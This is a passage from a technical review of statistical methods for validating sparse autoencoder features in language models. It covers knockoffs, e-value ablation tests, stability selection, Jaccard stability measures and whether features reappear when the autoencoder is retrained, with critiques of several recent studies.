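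The most serious doubt is about the copies. The paper claims in one place not to assume normality, but its abstract says it uses a "Gaussian surrogate" for the features. SAE features are far from normally distributed. Feature 26371, one of the highest-ranked, was active on 5.2% of the sentences and had an average activation of 0.161. It is never negative, but a normal distribution with the same mean and spread would put at least 40% of its values below zero.

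Normal copies also reproduce only the linear correlations between features. If a null feature has a nonlinear relationship with a useful one, it may help the probe in a way its copy cannot, which would raise its $W_j$. The true FDR could then exceed 10% by an unknown amount. A team could measure this problem by keeping the real activations, generating artificial labels from a few chosen features, and counting how many other features the method reports.

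The results also come from a single random draw of the copies. Another draw would give different values of $W_j$ and a different list, and features close to the threshold are the most likely to enter or leave it.

The paper supports its selection with a classifier accuracy of 77.4%, but this was measured on the training sentences, so it is not evidence about new ones. A figure caption attributes the accuracy to the selected features alone, while the main text attributes it to a probe on all 512 features and their copies. The paper also reports a Cohen's d of 1.79 between the $W_j$ values of selected and rejected features. This is circular, because the paper selected features by thresholding those same values. Even pure normal noise gives a d above 2 when its top quarter is compared with the rest.

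Enkhbayar also concludes that about 75% of the 512 features carry no task-relevant signal, but failing to select a feature does not show that it is null. It may have a weak effect or share its information with a near-duplicate. The paper's own figures suggest that more features are useful than the 129 selected. Of the 512 values of $W_j$, 332 were positive, so at most 180 were negative. If the copies behave as the theory requires, null features should be negative as often as positive, so only about 180 of the positive ones can be null. That leaves at least 152 useful features, or 30% of the total. If exactly 10% of the selected features were false discoveries, the list would include about 116 useful ones.

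The FDR is an average over repeated datasets, so it doesn't limit the proportion of false positives in any one list. It therefore doesn't support another claim in the paper, that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". The expected number of false features at this threshold is about 12, but the actual number could easily be 5 or 20 by chance.

Half of all null features should have a negative $W_j$, and knockoff+ uses these values to measure the noise. The paper instead treats features with strongly negative $W_j$ as misleading patterns that a simple correlation test would have selected. The negative values are more useful for judging which selected features to trust. The lowest was −0.445, for feature 12340, and noise could also have produced a value of 0.445. A selected feature just above 0.158 is therefore weakly supported on its own. The ten highest-ranked features, with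 values from 0.824 to 1.553, have much better support.

### E-values and ablation tests

*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) tests whether removing a feature changes the model's output. It measures evidence with e-values, which are never negative and have an average of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. An e-value is like the money held by someone who starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the hypothesis is true, the bettor cannot expect a profit, and the chance of ending with $1/\alpha$ dollars or more is at most $\alpha$. An e-value of 20 is therefore enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

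A researcher can multiply the e-values from successive batches of independent data, just as a bettor can stake all previous winnings on the next bet. The running product is called an e-process. Under the null hypothesis, the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, by Ville's inequality. The researcher can therefore check it after every batch and stop at any time. With ordinary p-values, repeated checking increases the false positive rate.

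To control the FDR with e-values, Wang and Ramdas (2022) proposed e-BH. The researcher sorts the $K$ e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$E_{(k)} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha k}$$

and reports the top $k$ features. If the list has $R$ features, each has an e-value of at least $K/(\alpha R)$, so $1/R$ is at most $\alpha E_i/K$ for each of them. Adding this up over the null features in the list gives

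$$\frac{V}{R} \le \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i\ \text{null}} E_i$$

Each null e-value averages at most 1 and there are at most $K$ of them, so the FDR is at most $\alpha$. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages whether or not the features are correlated, so e-BH controls the FDR under any dependence. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) notes that the guarantee also holds when the researcher stops the e-processes at a time that depends on the results.

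Khera builds an e-process for each feature by comparing the model's output with and without the feature. In a synthetic task with known answers and a target false discovery rate of 0.05, the method made no false discoveries in ten runs and found strong effects more often than weak ones. Khera also tested it on GPT-2 small using indirect object identification, a task in which the prompt mentions two people and repeats the name of the one giving something, and the model should name the recipient. The method kept six of 89 candidate features, each of which needed an e-value of at least 297 under the standard e-BH rule. Five of the six had published interpretations that fit the task.

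Gaussian knockoffs selected no features on the same data, but this is weak evidence that knockoffs are a poorer method. If Khera used knockoff+ with the same target of 0.05, the method had to select either no features or at least 20, so it could not have returned a list of six. Knockoffs also test for an association with the label, whereas the other method tests for an effect of ablation.

A feature can have a detectable effect without being necessary, although Khera describes the criterion as "causal necessity". *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied the same task and found that individual features contributed to predicting particular names, but the model was still correct on 98% of prompts when fifteen of them were ablated together. Researchers can estimate the size of an effect with a related method from Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which gives intervention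 effects confidence intervals that stay valid while the experiment is running.

Using e-values usually reduces power. One standard way to convert a p-value $p$ into an e-value is $0.5/\sqrt{p}$, so a p-value of 0.0001 becomes an e-value of 50, which is only enough to reject at the 2% level. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured the loss in a different setting, where language models search for patterns in another model's behaviour. Without correction, existing search methods had FDRs between 0.4 and 0.95. Using half the queries for fresh tests and applying e-BH lowered the FDR to around the target of 0.1, but reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average.

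E-values can also reduce the effect of chance in a single knockoff draw. *Improved E-Value Thresholds with Applications to Multiple and Sequential Testing* (2026) cites Ren and Barber (2024) on using e-values with knockoffs. An average of e-values is still an e-value, so a team can average each feature's e-values over many draws and then apply e-BH.

### Matching the method to the claim

These methods differ in what they treat as null, so a feature that passes one may fail another:

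| Method | A null feature | Main assumptions | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamini-Hochberg with two-sample tests | has the same distribution in both classes | independent or positively dependent p-values | the feature predicts the label on new prompts, perhaps weakly |
| Carlson | fires equally often in both groups | large sample, small $k$ | the feature predicts the group for new texts, perhaps weakly |
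| Mencattini and colleagues | shows no difference after adjusting for features already chosen | random treatment, an SAE that nearly separates the effects | the information sits mainly in this feature |
| Knockoffs | adds nothing given the other features tested | an accurate model of the features' joint distribution | the feature predicts the label and adds to the others tested |
| Khera | has no effect when ablated | valid e-values, candidates chosen on other data | changing the feature changes the output |

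The evidence only partly supports the claim that the information is in particular features. In Enkhbayar's study, for instance, a selected feature might be a proxy for one of the 32,256 features that the activity filter removed.

Controlling the false discovery rate for associations also provides little information about the effects of interventions. Guo and colleagues selected features by applying Benjamini-Hochberg to tests of their importance. They estimated that steering along those features typically had only 3–5% of the effect that a linear probe implied.

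None of the five methods tests whether a feature responds to the concept itself. A feature for the word "dose" could pass even the ablation test if the model uses that word to produce its answer.

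## Repeating the selection on subsamples

A team that has chosen 20 features can also check them by rerunning the selector on random subsets of its prompts and counting how often each feature is selected. If feature 9,041 was chosen because of a few unusual prompts, it will often drop out when some of them are missing. In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) turned this idea into a procedure with a bound on the number of false selections.

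### The procedure

With 200 prompts, stability selection has four steps:

1. Draw 100 prompts at random, 50 from each class.
2. Run the whole selector on them and record which features it picks.
3. Repeat this about 100 times, starting from the full 200 prompts each time.
4. Keep the features that the selector picked in at least a set share of the runs, such as 90%.

The selector can be any method that a computer can rerun, such as a ranking by d or an L1 probe. A person who selects features by reading examples and keeping the ones that make sense would have to do this a hundred times, once for each subsample. Prompts that share a template or source text should stay together when subsampling, just as they should when splitting the data.

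Meinshausen and Bühlmann tried the procedure on 115 bacterial samples with 4,088 genes each. They left six genes associated with vitamin production intact and shuffled the values of the other 4,082 across samples, which made those genes null. A lasso with a penalty tuned by cross-validation picked 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all intact.

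### The bound on false selections

Let $p$ be the number of candidates, $q$ the average number of features the selector picks per run, $\pi$ the threshold and $V$ the number of null features on the final list. For thresholds above one half, Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that

$$\mathbb{E}[V] \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}$$

With 16,384 features, a threshold of 0.9 and a selector that picks 50 features per run, the bound on expected false selections is $2{,}500 / (0.8 \times 16{,}384)$, or 0.19. If the selector picks 200 per run, the bound rises to about 3. The bound stays at or below 1 if the selector picks at most 114 per run.

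The proof is easiest to follow in *Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011), which draws the half-samples in complementary pairs, so the two halves of a pair share no prompts. Suppose the selector picks a feature in 90% of the half-samples. The 10% where it misses the feature affect at most 20% of the pairs, so it picks the feature in both halves of at least 80% of the pairs. In general, this share is at least $2\pi - 1$, where $\pi$ is the fraction of half-samples in which the selector picks the feature.

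The two halves of a pair are independent, so if the selector picks the feature with probability $r$ on a fresh dataset of 100 prompts, it picks the feature in both halves with probability $r^2$. The share of pairs in which this happens therefore averages $r^2$, and by Markov's inequality it reaches $2\pi - 1$ with probability at most $r^2/(2\pi-1)$. If $r$ is at most $q/p$ for every null feature, summing this limit over at most $p$ null features gives the bound.

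Meinshausen and Bühlmann's guarantee that $r$ is at most $q/p$ requires two assumptions. The first is mild: the selector must do no worse than random guessing. The second is that the null features are exchangeable, meaning that the selector is equally likely to pick any of them, or any group of them of a given size. This second assumption is doubtful for SAE features. If the team ranks by difference in means, a null feature with a scale 50 times larger than the rest will have a large difference in almost every half-sample, so the selector will keep picking it.

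Shah and Samworth's bound needs neither assumption and holds even with a single pair, though they recommend 50. However, it applies to features whose probability $r$ is at or below the average $q/p$, rather than to null features. That average is about 0.3% in the example with 50 picks. The large-scale null feature falls outside the bound because the selector picks it so often. The bound therefore supports a claim about the selector, that it would tend to pick the same feature from another 100 prompts of the same kind.

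They also derive tighter bounds by assuming that the selection frequencies have a fairly smooth distribution. On the colon tumour data that Ambroise and McLachlan reanalysed, they allowed 0.1 expected false selections and had the lasso pick eight genes per run. With the original bound, the procedure selected an average of 0.5 genes, and a classifier using them had a held-out error of about 28%, compared with 33% for calling every sample cancerous. With the tighter bound, it selected an average of 2.3 genes, and the error fell to about 17%.

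### How strict the threshold is

When features are ranked by d, a stability threshold is nearly the same as a cutoff on the full-data score. Suppose the features are independent and the selector keeps the 50 with the largest absolute d. A feature needs a z of about 2.96 in a half-sample to make the list. Across half-samples, its z has a mean equal to its full-data z divided by $\sqrt{2}$ and a standard deviation of about 0.71. To make the list in 90% of half-samples, it needs a full-data z of about 5.5.

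| Threshold | Bound on false selections | Expected number if all features are null | Chance of keeping a feature with a true d of 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.0007 | 0.21 |

For comparison, a single even split had a 32% chance of detecting this feature, and a Bonferroni test on the full data had about a 50% chance. Meinshausen and Bühlmann report that results vary little for thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9, but for a feature of this strength the threshold matters a good deal. The bound is also very loose at 0.9, so a team that relies on it alone will lose more power than necessary.

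Subsampling adds no new prompts. If a null feature has a z of 6 on the full data by chance, the classifier will select it in about 96% of the half-samples, because each half-sample retains most of the coincidence that raised its score.

The number of picks per run, $q$, matters as much as the threshold. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) advises setting $q$ high enough for all the real variables to fit. If each run picks 20 of 50 equally strong features, each feature is picked in only 40% of runs on average, and the final list may be almost empty. But a large $q$ makes the bound useless. Barnard's software counts a feature as selected in a run if its importance is above the median, so $q$ is half the number of candidates. With 16,384 features and the software's default threshold of 0.7, the bound would allow 10,240 false selections. Barnard presents the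 procedure as a way to get reproducible features, does not claim this error control, and notes that an excluded feature may still be informative.

### When near-identical features split the vote

Stability selection with an L1 probe can miss the strongest signal in the data. Suppose features 9,041 and 12,207 are nearly identical, so the probe selects only one of them in each run. Which one it selects depends on chance differences between half-samples, so each is selected in about half the runs. Both fall below a threshold of 0.9, or even 0.6, although the probe selected one of them every time.

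Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, prove that this happens with the lasso. In their example, the outcome depends on a hidden variable and a slightly weaker observed one. The analyst also observes two noisy copies of the hidden variable. If the copies are accurate enough, then as the sample grows, the lasso's first two picks are almost always one copy and the weaker variable. The selection frequencies tend towards 1/2 for each copy and 1 for the weaker variable, so stability selection ranks the weaker variable above the copies, even though each copy is a better predictor. In a simulation with ten copies, the copies were selected less often than many weak variables, although each copy predicted the outcome better than any of those variables did.

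Real activations contain many such near-duplicates. Cavus and colleagues found that 19 of the 22 neurons their L1 probes selected in one model correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron the probe had left out. Ranking by d avoids the problem because it usually keeps both features.

### Grouping features and changing the penalty

One remedy is to cluster correlated features first and count the runs in which the probe picks at least one feature from a cluster. Faletto and Bien show that Shah and Samworth's bound for single features also holds for clusters. The team can form the clusters from the activations, without using the labels. In the example, the pair would then have a frequency near 100%.

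The team can therefore claim that the cluster reliably predicts the label, but not that feature 9,041 is the medical-advice feature. Faletto and Bien offer a version that keeps only the most frequently selected member of each cluster, but the choice between two near-copies is nearly random. Reporting the whole cluster, with the selection frequency for each member and for the group, is more informative. Clusters of very different sizes also need some care, because a cluster of 50 null features has more chances to be selected by luck than a single null feature does.

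Another remedy is the elastic net, which adds a squared penalty to the L1 penalty. If two features are identical, giving each a weight of 0.5 produces the same predictions as giving one of them a weight of 1. The L1 penalty is also the same, but splitting the weight lowers the sum of squares from 1 to 0.5. The elastic net therefore splits the weight, and both features can pass the threshold. The selection of a feature then no longer suggests that it adds anything to the others.

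The squared penalty can also help with a different failure, which *2D Stability Selection* (Nouraie, Zhu and Muller, 2026) describes as "stable but wrong" selection. The lasso shrinks the weight of every relevant variable, which leaves part of each one's effect in the residuals. An irrelevant variable that is moderately correlated with several relevant ones can pick up all these remainders. If the relevant variables are uncorrelated with each other and all have positive effects, the lasso tends to pick the irrelevant variable when its correlations with them add up to more than 1, and a larger sample does not help.

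In a simulation by Nouraie and colleagues with 100 observations and 1,000 variables, ten irrelevant variables of this kind were selected in 47% of half-samples on average. The four weaker relevant variables were selected in 56%, so no threshold could reliably separate the two groups. The researchers then added random noise to the variables before each run, which on average acts like a squared penalty. At a moderate noise level, the irrelevant variables were selected only 9% of the time. An elastic net without noise also excluded them. However, the researchers also prove that the squared penalty can make the lasso pick a wrong variable it would otherwise have left out, so a team should compare several penalty settings.

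### Reading the Jaccard similarity between runs

Researchers often summarise stability as the average Jaccard similarity between the feature sets selected in different runs. Two sets of 20 features that share 10 have a Jaccard similarity of 10/30, or 0.33. At a similarity of 0.5, they share about 13.

Two random sets of $k$ features out of $p$ share $k^2/p$ on average, which gives a Jaccard similarity of about $k/(2p-k)$. For 20 features out of 16,384 this is 0.0006. For 129 out of 512, the numbers in Enkhbayar's sentiment study, it is 0.14. *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) uses a consistency index that corrects for this. If two sets share $r$ features, the index is

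$$\frac{rp - k^2}{k(p-k)}$$

which averages 0 for random sets and equals 1 for identical ones.

Random sets are too weak a baseline, however, because the runs share prompts and therefore noise. Two random half-samples of one dataset share about half their prompts. If all 16,384 features are null and independent, the top 20 by d from two such half-samples will have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.02. Two training sets in five-fold cross-validation share 75% of their prompts, which raises the similarity to about 0.10, roughly 170 times the value for random sets.

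Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, report figures that need this correction. They used L1 probes to find which of 9,216 activation dimensions in the language model BERT distinguish human from AI-written text. For each of six text generators, they ran the selector 15 times, using five-fold cross-validation with three random shuffles, and kept the dimensions selected in at least 80% of the runs. The average Jaccard similarity was between 0.67 and 0.76, which they describe as 150 to 230 times above chance. With the same numbers of candidates and picks, a ranking of pure noise would reach just under 0.2, so the selections are clearly more stable than noise, but by a factor of about four.

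The penalty and sample size were also chosen to maximise the lowest Jaccard similarity across generators, so the reported similarities are probably somewhat inflated. A probe on all the dimensions lost little accuracy when the selected dimensions were replaced with their average values, so the same units can be selected repeatedly even when other units carry much of the same information.

A low Jaccard similarity can have a harmless cause. If a probe picks one feature at random from each of ten near-identical pairs, two runs will agree on about five of their ten picks, for a Jaccard similarity of about 0.33, although both sets contain the same information. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares measures that allow for such substitutions. A simpler check is to recompute the similarity with clusters in place of features.

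The meaning of a Jaccard similarity also depends on what changed between runs. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) retrained L1 probes with five random seeds and got an average similarity of 0.467. They say this confirms that the selected neurons "reflect genuine signal". But an L1-penalised logistic regression normally has a single best solution for a given dataset and penalty. If the seed affects only the solver, every seed should lead to the same neurons, even with shuffled labels. A value of 1 would then not be evidence of a signal, and a value of 0.467 would suggest that the solver had stopped too early. If the seed also changed how the data were divided to choose the penalty, that could explain some of the variation. In either case, changing the seed doesn't measure how the selection would vary with different examples. That requires resampling the examples,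 as Cavus and colleagues did when they got averages between 0.45 and 0.69.

### Stability selection inside language models

The closest published application is to neurons. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked a Qwen model for academic references and labelled each part of a reference, such as the title or the authors, as right or wrong. To choose among 1.77 million neurons, they ran an elastic net on 20 half-size subsamples and kept the neurons that were selected in more than 60% of them and had positive weights. The number kept ranged from 30 for document identifiers to 224 for titles.

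They state that the bound on false selections is well below one. With their threshold, that requires the elastic net to pick fewer than about 600 neurons per run. The bound also assumes that null neurons are exchangeable, which is doubtful. Twenty runs are few for a threshold of 60%, since a neuron with a true selection frequency of 50% would pass about 13% of the time. Their other check is more convincing. When they shuffled the labels and repeated the whole procedure, no neuron passed.

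Chen and colleagues requested references on the same 50 topics in eight citation styles, so the model presumably produced many references several times. They kept each topic entirely in either the training data or the test data. Each subsample should likewise include or exclude whole topics, because otherwise copies of one reference can land in most subsamples and make the neurons that respond to it look stable. Shuffling the labels one reference at a time would not expose this problem, because it can also give copies of the same reference different labels.

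Nobody appears to have published a full stability selection on SAE features. Computing time is unlikely to be the reason, since Meinshausen and Bühlmann needed only about ten seconds for 100 lasso runs on 1,000 variables in 2009. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that some features do not reappear when researchers retrain the SAE, so the results of stability selection would hold only for the SAE in use.

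A confound can be stable across subsamples. A feature that responds only to the word "dose" could be selected in all 100 runs, and could even be more stable than a feature for medical advice itself if the word separates these prompts more cleanly than the concept does. Drawing more subsamples, raising the threshold or grouping correlated features would not remove the confound.

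## Checking whether a feature survives retraining the autoencoder

Held-out prompts and subsampling both leave the SAE unchanged, so neither can show whether feature 9,041 would reappear if the team retrained the SAE with a different seed. Training starts from random weights, so different seeds can produce many different SAEs that reconstruct the activations about equally well.

Whether a feature survives retraining matters when the claim is about the language model, not just one SAE. A team that only wants to flag medical questions with a particular SAE can rely on the feature's held-out AUROC, because it will never use another SAE. But if the team claims that the language model represents medical advice with feature 9,041, other SAEs trained on the same activations should contain a similar feature.

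### Matching features between dictionaries

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 9,041 in one run has no connection with feature 9,041 in another. Researchers match features by comparing their decoder directions, and usually count two as a match if the cosine of the angle between them is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. Even so, a match is very unlikely to be luck. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's activations, the closest of 16,384 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.14.

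The simplest rule for matching features between two dictionaries pairs each feature with the most similar one in the other dictionary, so two features can share a match. A one-to-one assignment instead pairs all the features in the way that maximizes their total similarity. On GPT-2, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found almost the same set of matched features with either rule.

Some researchers also compare encoder directions, because the encoder determines when a feature fires. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) count a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both match it to the same counterpart, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports a similar measure alongside looser ones. It uses the absolute value of the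 decoder cosine, so features that point in opposite directions can count as similar.

### How many features reappear

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. Most were TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30% of them. On the smaller Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 features shared 42%. When they compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

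Many features with no close match in another training run still had convincing descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its nearest counterpart in another run had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words. A clear interpretation is therefore weak evidence that a feature will reappear after retraining.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* measured how often each feature reappears. It trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and $k = 64$. If $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in one dictionary and $d_j^{(r)}$ is the direction of feature $j$ in run $r$, the reappearance rate over the other 95 runs is

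$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{r=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_j \cos\left(d_i, d_j^{(r)}\right) \ge 0.7\right]$$

On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of runs. Around 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% in at most 5%. The paper concentrates on these two groups, but the other 38% are too many to ignore. Their average works out to roughly 60% of runs, so a single retraining is a poor test of whether one of these features is stable.

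Stability also depends on the type of SAE. These are some of the paper's results for GPT-2:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Reappear in at most 5% of runs | Reappear in at least 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 0.3% | 81% |
| JumpReLU (learned firing thresholds) | 58 | 88% | 3% | 62% |
| TopK, $k = 32$ | 32 | 86% | 5% | 62% |
| TopK, $k = 64$ | 64 | 89% | 10% | 52% |

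The L1 penalty gives the most stable features but the worst reconstruction. Longer training improves stability, but for TopK with $k = 64$, the share of features that almost never reappear levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a much steeper decline at higher $k$. They trained three SAEs at each of three sparsity levels on Pythia-70M, and called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other runs. By this test, 64% of features were stable at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and 3% at $k = 256$. At $k = 256$, 69% of the features never fired, but only about 16% of those that did were stable. With two comparisons, a feature that reappears in 60% of runs would count as stable 36% of the time, so these figures are not comparable with those from the 96 SAEs.

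Very small dictionaries can be much more consistent. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained its 15-feature SAE five times, and on average 93.3% of the features matched between runs.

Whether a feature survives retraining also depends on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on up to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one TopK variant on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that met Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction and probing accuracy were already close to the reference by then, so good scores on those tests don't show that the individual features would stay the same with more data.

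Even these figures may overstate how well features survive retraining. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples have the same feature number in both dictionaries, which suggests that those runs started from the same random weights. The seed studies on Pythia-160M, GPT-2 and Pythia-70M kept the data order fixed, which probably makes features easier to match.

### What a matching direction leaves open

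*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that, for some dictionaries, two encoders with the same dictionary can reconstruct the activations equally well while turning on different features. In TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with $k = 40$, matched directions had an average cosine of 0.81, but the sets of active features had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.40, which corresponds to sharing about 23 of the 40 features active on a token.

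This average includes poorly matched features. For features that Lim and colleagues classed as stable, the median correlation between a feature's activations and those of its match was 0.90 at $k = 64$. Features that match well in direction therefore usually fire on the same tokens, but the team should check this for the features it reports.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features have the same effect when ablated in vision encoders, which turn images into vectors. Li ablated a feature, separately ablated its match from another run, and compared the changes in the vision encoder's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from ablating the original feature. Across three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. Among pairs whose encoder and decoder cosines both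 exceeded 0.7, 59%, 79% and 89% passed. The numbers may differ for language models.

A cheaper check compares what the two features add to the activations at the SAE's own layer. The relative squared error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine of their directions, $\rho$ is the cosine of their activations across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall activation sizes. Li's rule predicts a pass if this is at most 0.25, and it was right for about 99% of pairs. Even with the best possible $r$, the error is $1 - (c\rho)^2$, so the rule requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. A pair that only just reaches the usual cosine threshold of 0.7 cannot pass.

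### Predicting stability from one training run

Lim and colleagues found that a researcher with only one SAE can estimate which features would reappear if it were retrained. They trained a logistic regression on six statistics: how often a feature fires, how strongly it fires, how much reconstruction worsens without it, the size of its encoder direction, its encoder bias, and how close its direction is to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. At $k = 64$ the classifier separated stable from unstable features with an AUROC of 0.869. Closeness to neighbours alone gave 0.816, and firing frequency alone gave 0.610.

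These scores leave out features that matched in only one of the other two runs, which are probably the hardest to classify. The classifier also needs labels from several training runs, though it transfers fairly well to other models. Trained on Pythia-70M, it scored 0.846 on Pythia-160M. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772 with the statistics rescaled to that model, but did worse than guessing without rescaling. The classifier could help a team decide which features to check first, but a claim about any one feature still requires retraining.

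### Why the most important features may be the least stable

A team might narrow its 20 features down to those whose ablation changes the output most. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) show that this kind of ranking can favour features that won't reappear after retraining. They ranked SAE features by how much a model's prediction loss rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

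The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values that many models produce at a few positions, often the first token. They stretch the activations along a single direction, the first principal component, which accounts for 97% of the variance in GPT-2. An SAE has to reconstruct this component well, but it can do so in many ways. Let $v$ be the direction of the component, $c$ its size on some token, and $u$ any direction of length one at right angles to $v$. Then

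$$c\,v = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{v+u}{\sqrt{2}} + \frac{c}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{v-u}{\sqrt{2}}$$

so two features that point along $v+u$ and $v-u$ can replace one that points along $v$. Reconstruction works equally well for every choice of $u$, and different seeds lead to different choices. Zeroing one of the two features does a lot of damage because the other feature's $u$ component no longer cancels out.

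An L1 penalty favours the single feature because its activation is $c$, while the pair's activations add up to $1.41c$. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to their GPT-2 SAEs, the share of the top 50 features that reappeared after retraining rose from 6% to 95%.

For an existing SAE, they suggest excluding features whose squared cosine with the first principal component is 0.01 or more. This removed less than 4% of features in every model, and between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 reappeared after retraining. In the two Gemma models they studied, the top features were reproducible even without the correction. Ranking by Cohen's d should be less vulnerable than ranking by ablation, because massive activations occur in most prompts whatever the label.

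### Artefacts or different bases for the same subspace

A feature that fails to reappear may be an artefact of the random starting weights. Or it may lie in a subspace that every SAE finds but each describes with a different basis. In the simple case of the first principal component, the component is real but the choice of $u$ is arbitrary.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* shows in a simulation that the second explanation is possible. The simulation used artificial activations built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a shared plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. The directions learned for the 20 still spanned similar subspaces in different runs.

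In GPT-2, the main directions of the unstable features from one run also accounted well for the unstable features from other runs. However, the subspace is very large, with an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768 (59–65%), compared with about 620 for the stable features. The match between runs is evidence that unstable features as a group tend to occupy the same region, but it does little to locate information on medical advice. The paper also cautions that its results do not show that every unstable feature arises this way.

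Other results fit the artefact reading better. Unstable features fired less than half as often as stable ones, and masking them had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions. Descriptions of unstable features were often about word fragments. Lim and colleagues had expected features in crowded regions to be less stable, since an SAE would have more freedom to choose among directions there, but these features were more stable. Both explanations are probably right for some features. Another possibility, suggested by Paulo and Belrose's results, is that each run learns only some of the interpretable features available.

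If feature 9,041 is an artefact, the team can still use it as a predictor but should not describe it as part of how the language model works. If the feature reflects one choice of basis, the model contains the information, but the exact set of prompts on which the feature fires depends on the seed, so the team should make its claim about the subspace. Either case could explain a missing match in the retrained autoencoder, so the team needs further tests to distinguish them.

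### Rerunning the selection in several dictionaries

The team can test its own result as follows:

1. Train about five SAEs with the same size and sparsity, using different seeds and data orders.
2. Run the whole selection in each SAE, using only the selection half of the prompts.
3. Match the selected features by direction and by activation.
4. Score each SAE's selected features on the test half.

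Public SAEs may not be independent enough for this check. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed.

For the third step, a reasonable minimum is a decoder cosine of 0.7 and an activation correlation of 0.5, which Lim and colleagues used as an additional check. To claim that ablating either feature has the same effect, the team should also apply Li's stricter rule and then run the ablations.

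If feature 9,041 has a match in all four other dictionaries and the selector picks that match each time, the result probably doesn't depend on one training run. Four matches are limited evidence, since a feature that reappears in only 60% of runs would match in all four 13% of the time. If a match exists but the selector doesn't pick it, only the feature is reproducible, not its place in the top 20. If there is no match but other features predict the label equally well on the test half, the information is in the model but isn't specific to feature 9,041.

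The test half is still necessary because all five selections use the same prompts. A null feature that happens to fit those prompts could be selected in every dictionary that contains it.

When single features don't match, the team can compare the subspaces they span. It puts the decoder directions of one SAE's selected features into the columns of a matrix $X$, and finds the five main directions of another SAE's selected features by singular value decomposition. If $P$ is the projection onto those five directions, the share of $X$ that they capture is

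$$\frac{\|PX\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304-dimensional activations, five random directions would capture about 0.2%. A more demanding comparison uses features selected with shuffled labels. If the overlap is high, the team can project the activations onto the five directions, train a probe on the selection half and test it on the other half. It could then report a five-dimensional subspace that predicts requests for medical advice. A subspace has no single activation value, though, so the team can't describe it by reading one list of top examples.

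A team that needs individual features can instead build a more stable dictionary. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* pooled features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting SAE. This SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features, although the extra training made some features less stable again.

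## Choosing a baseline that had the same chance to look good

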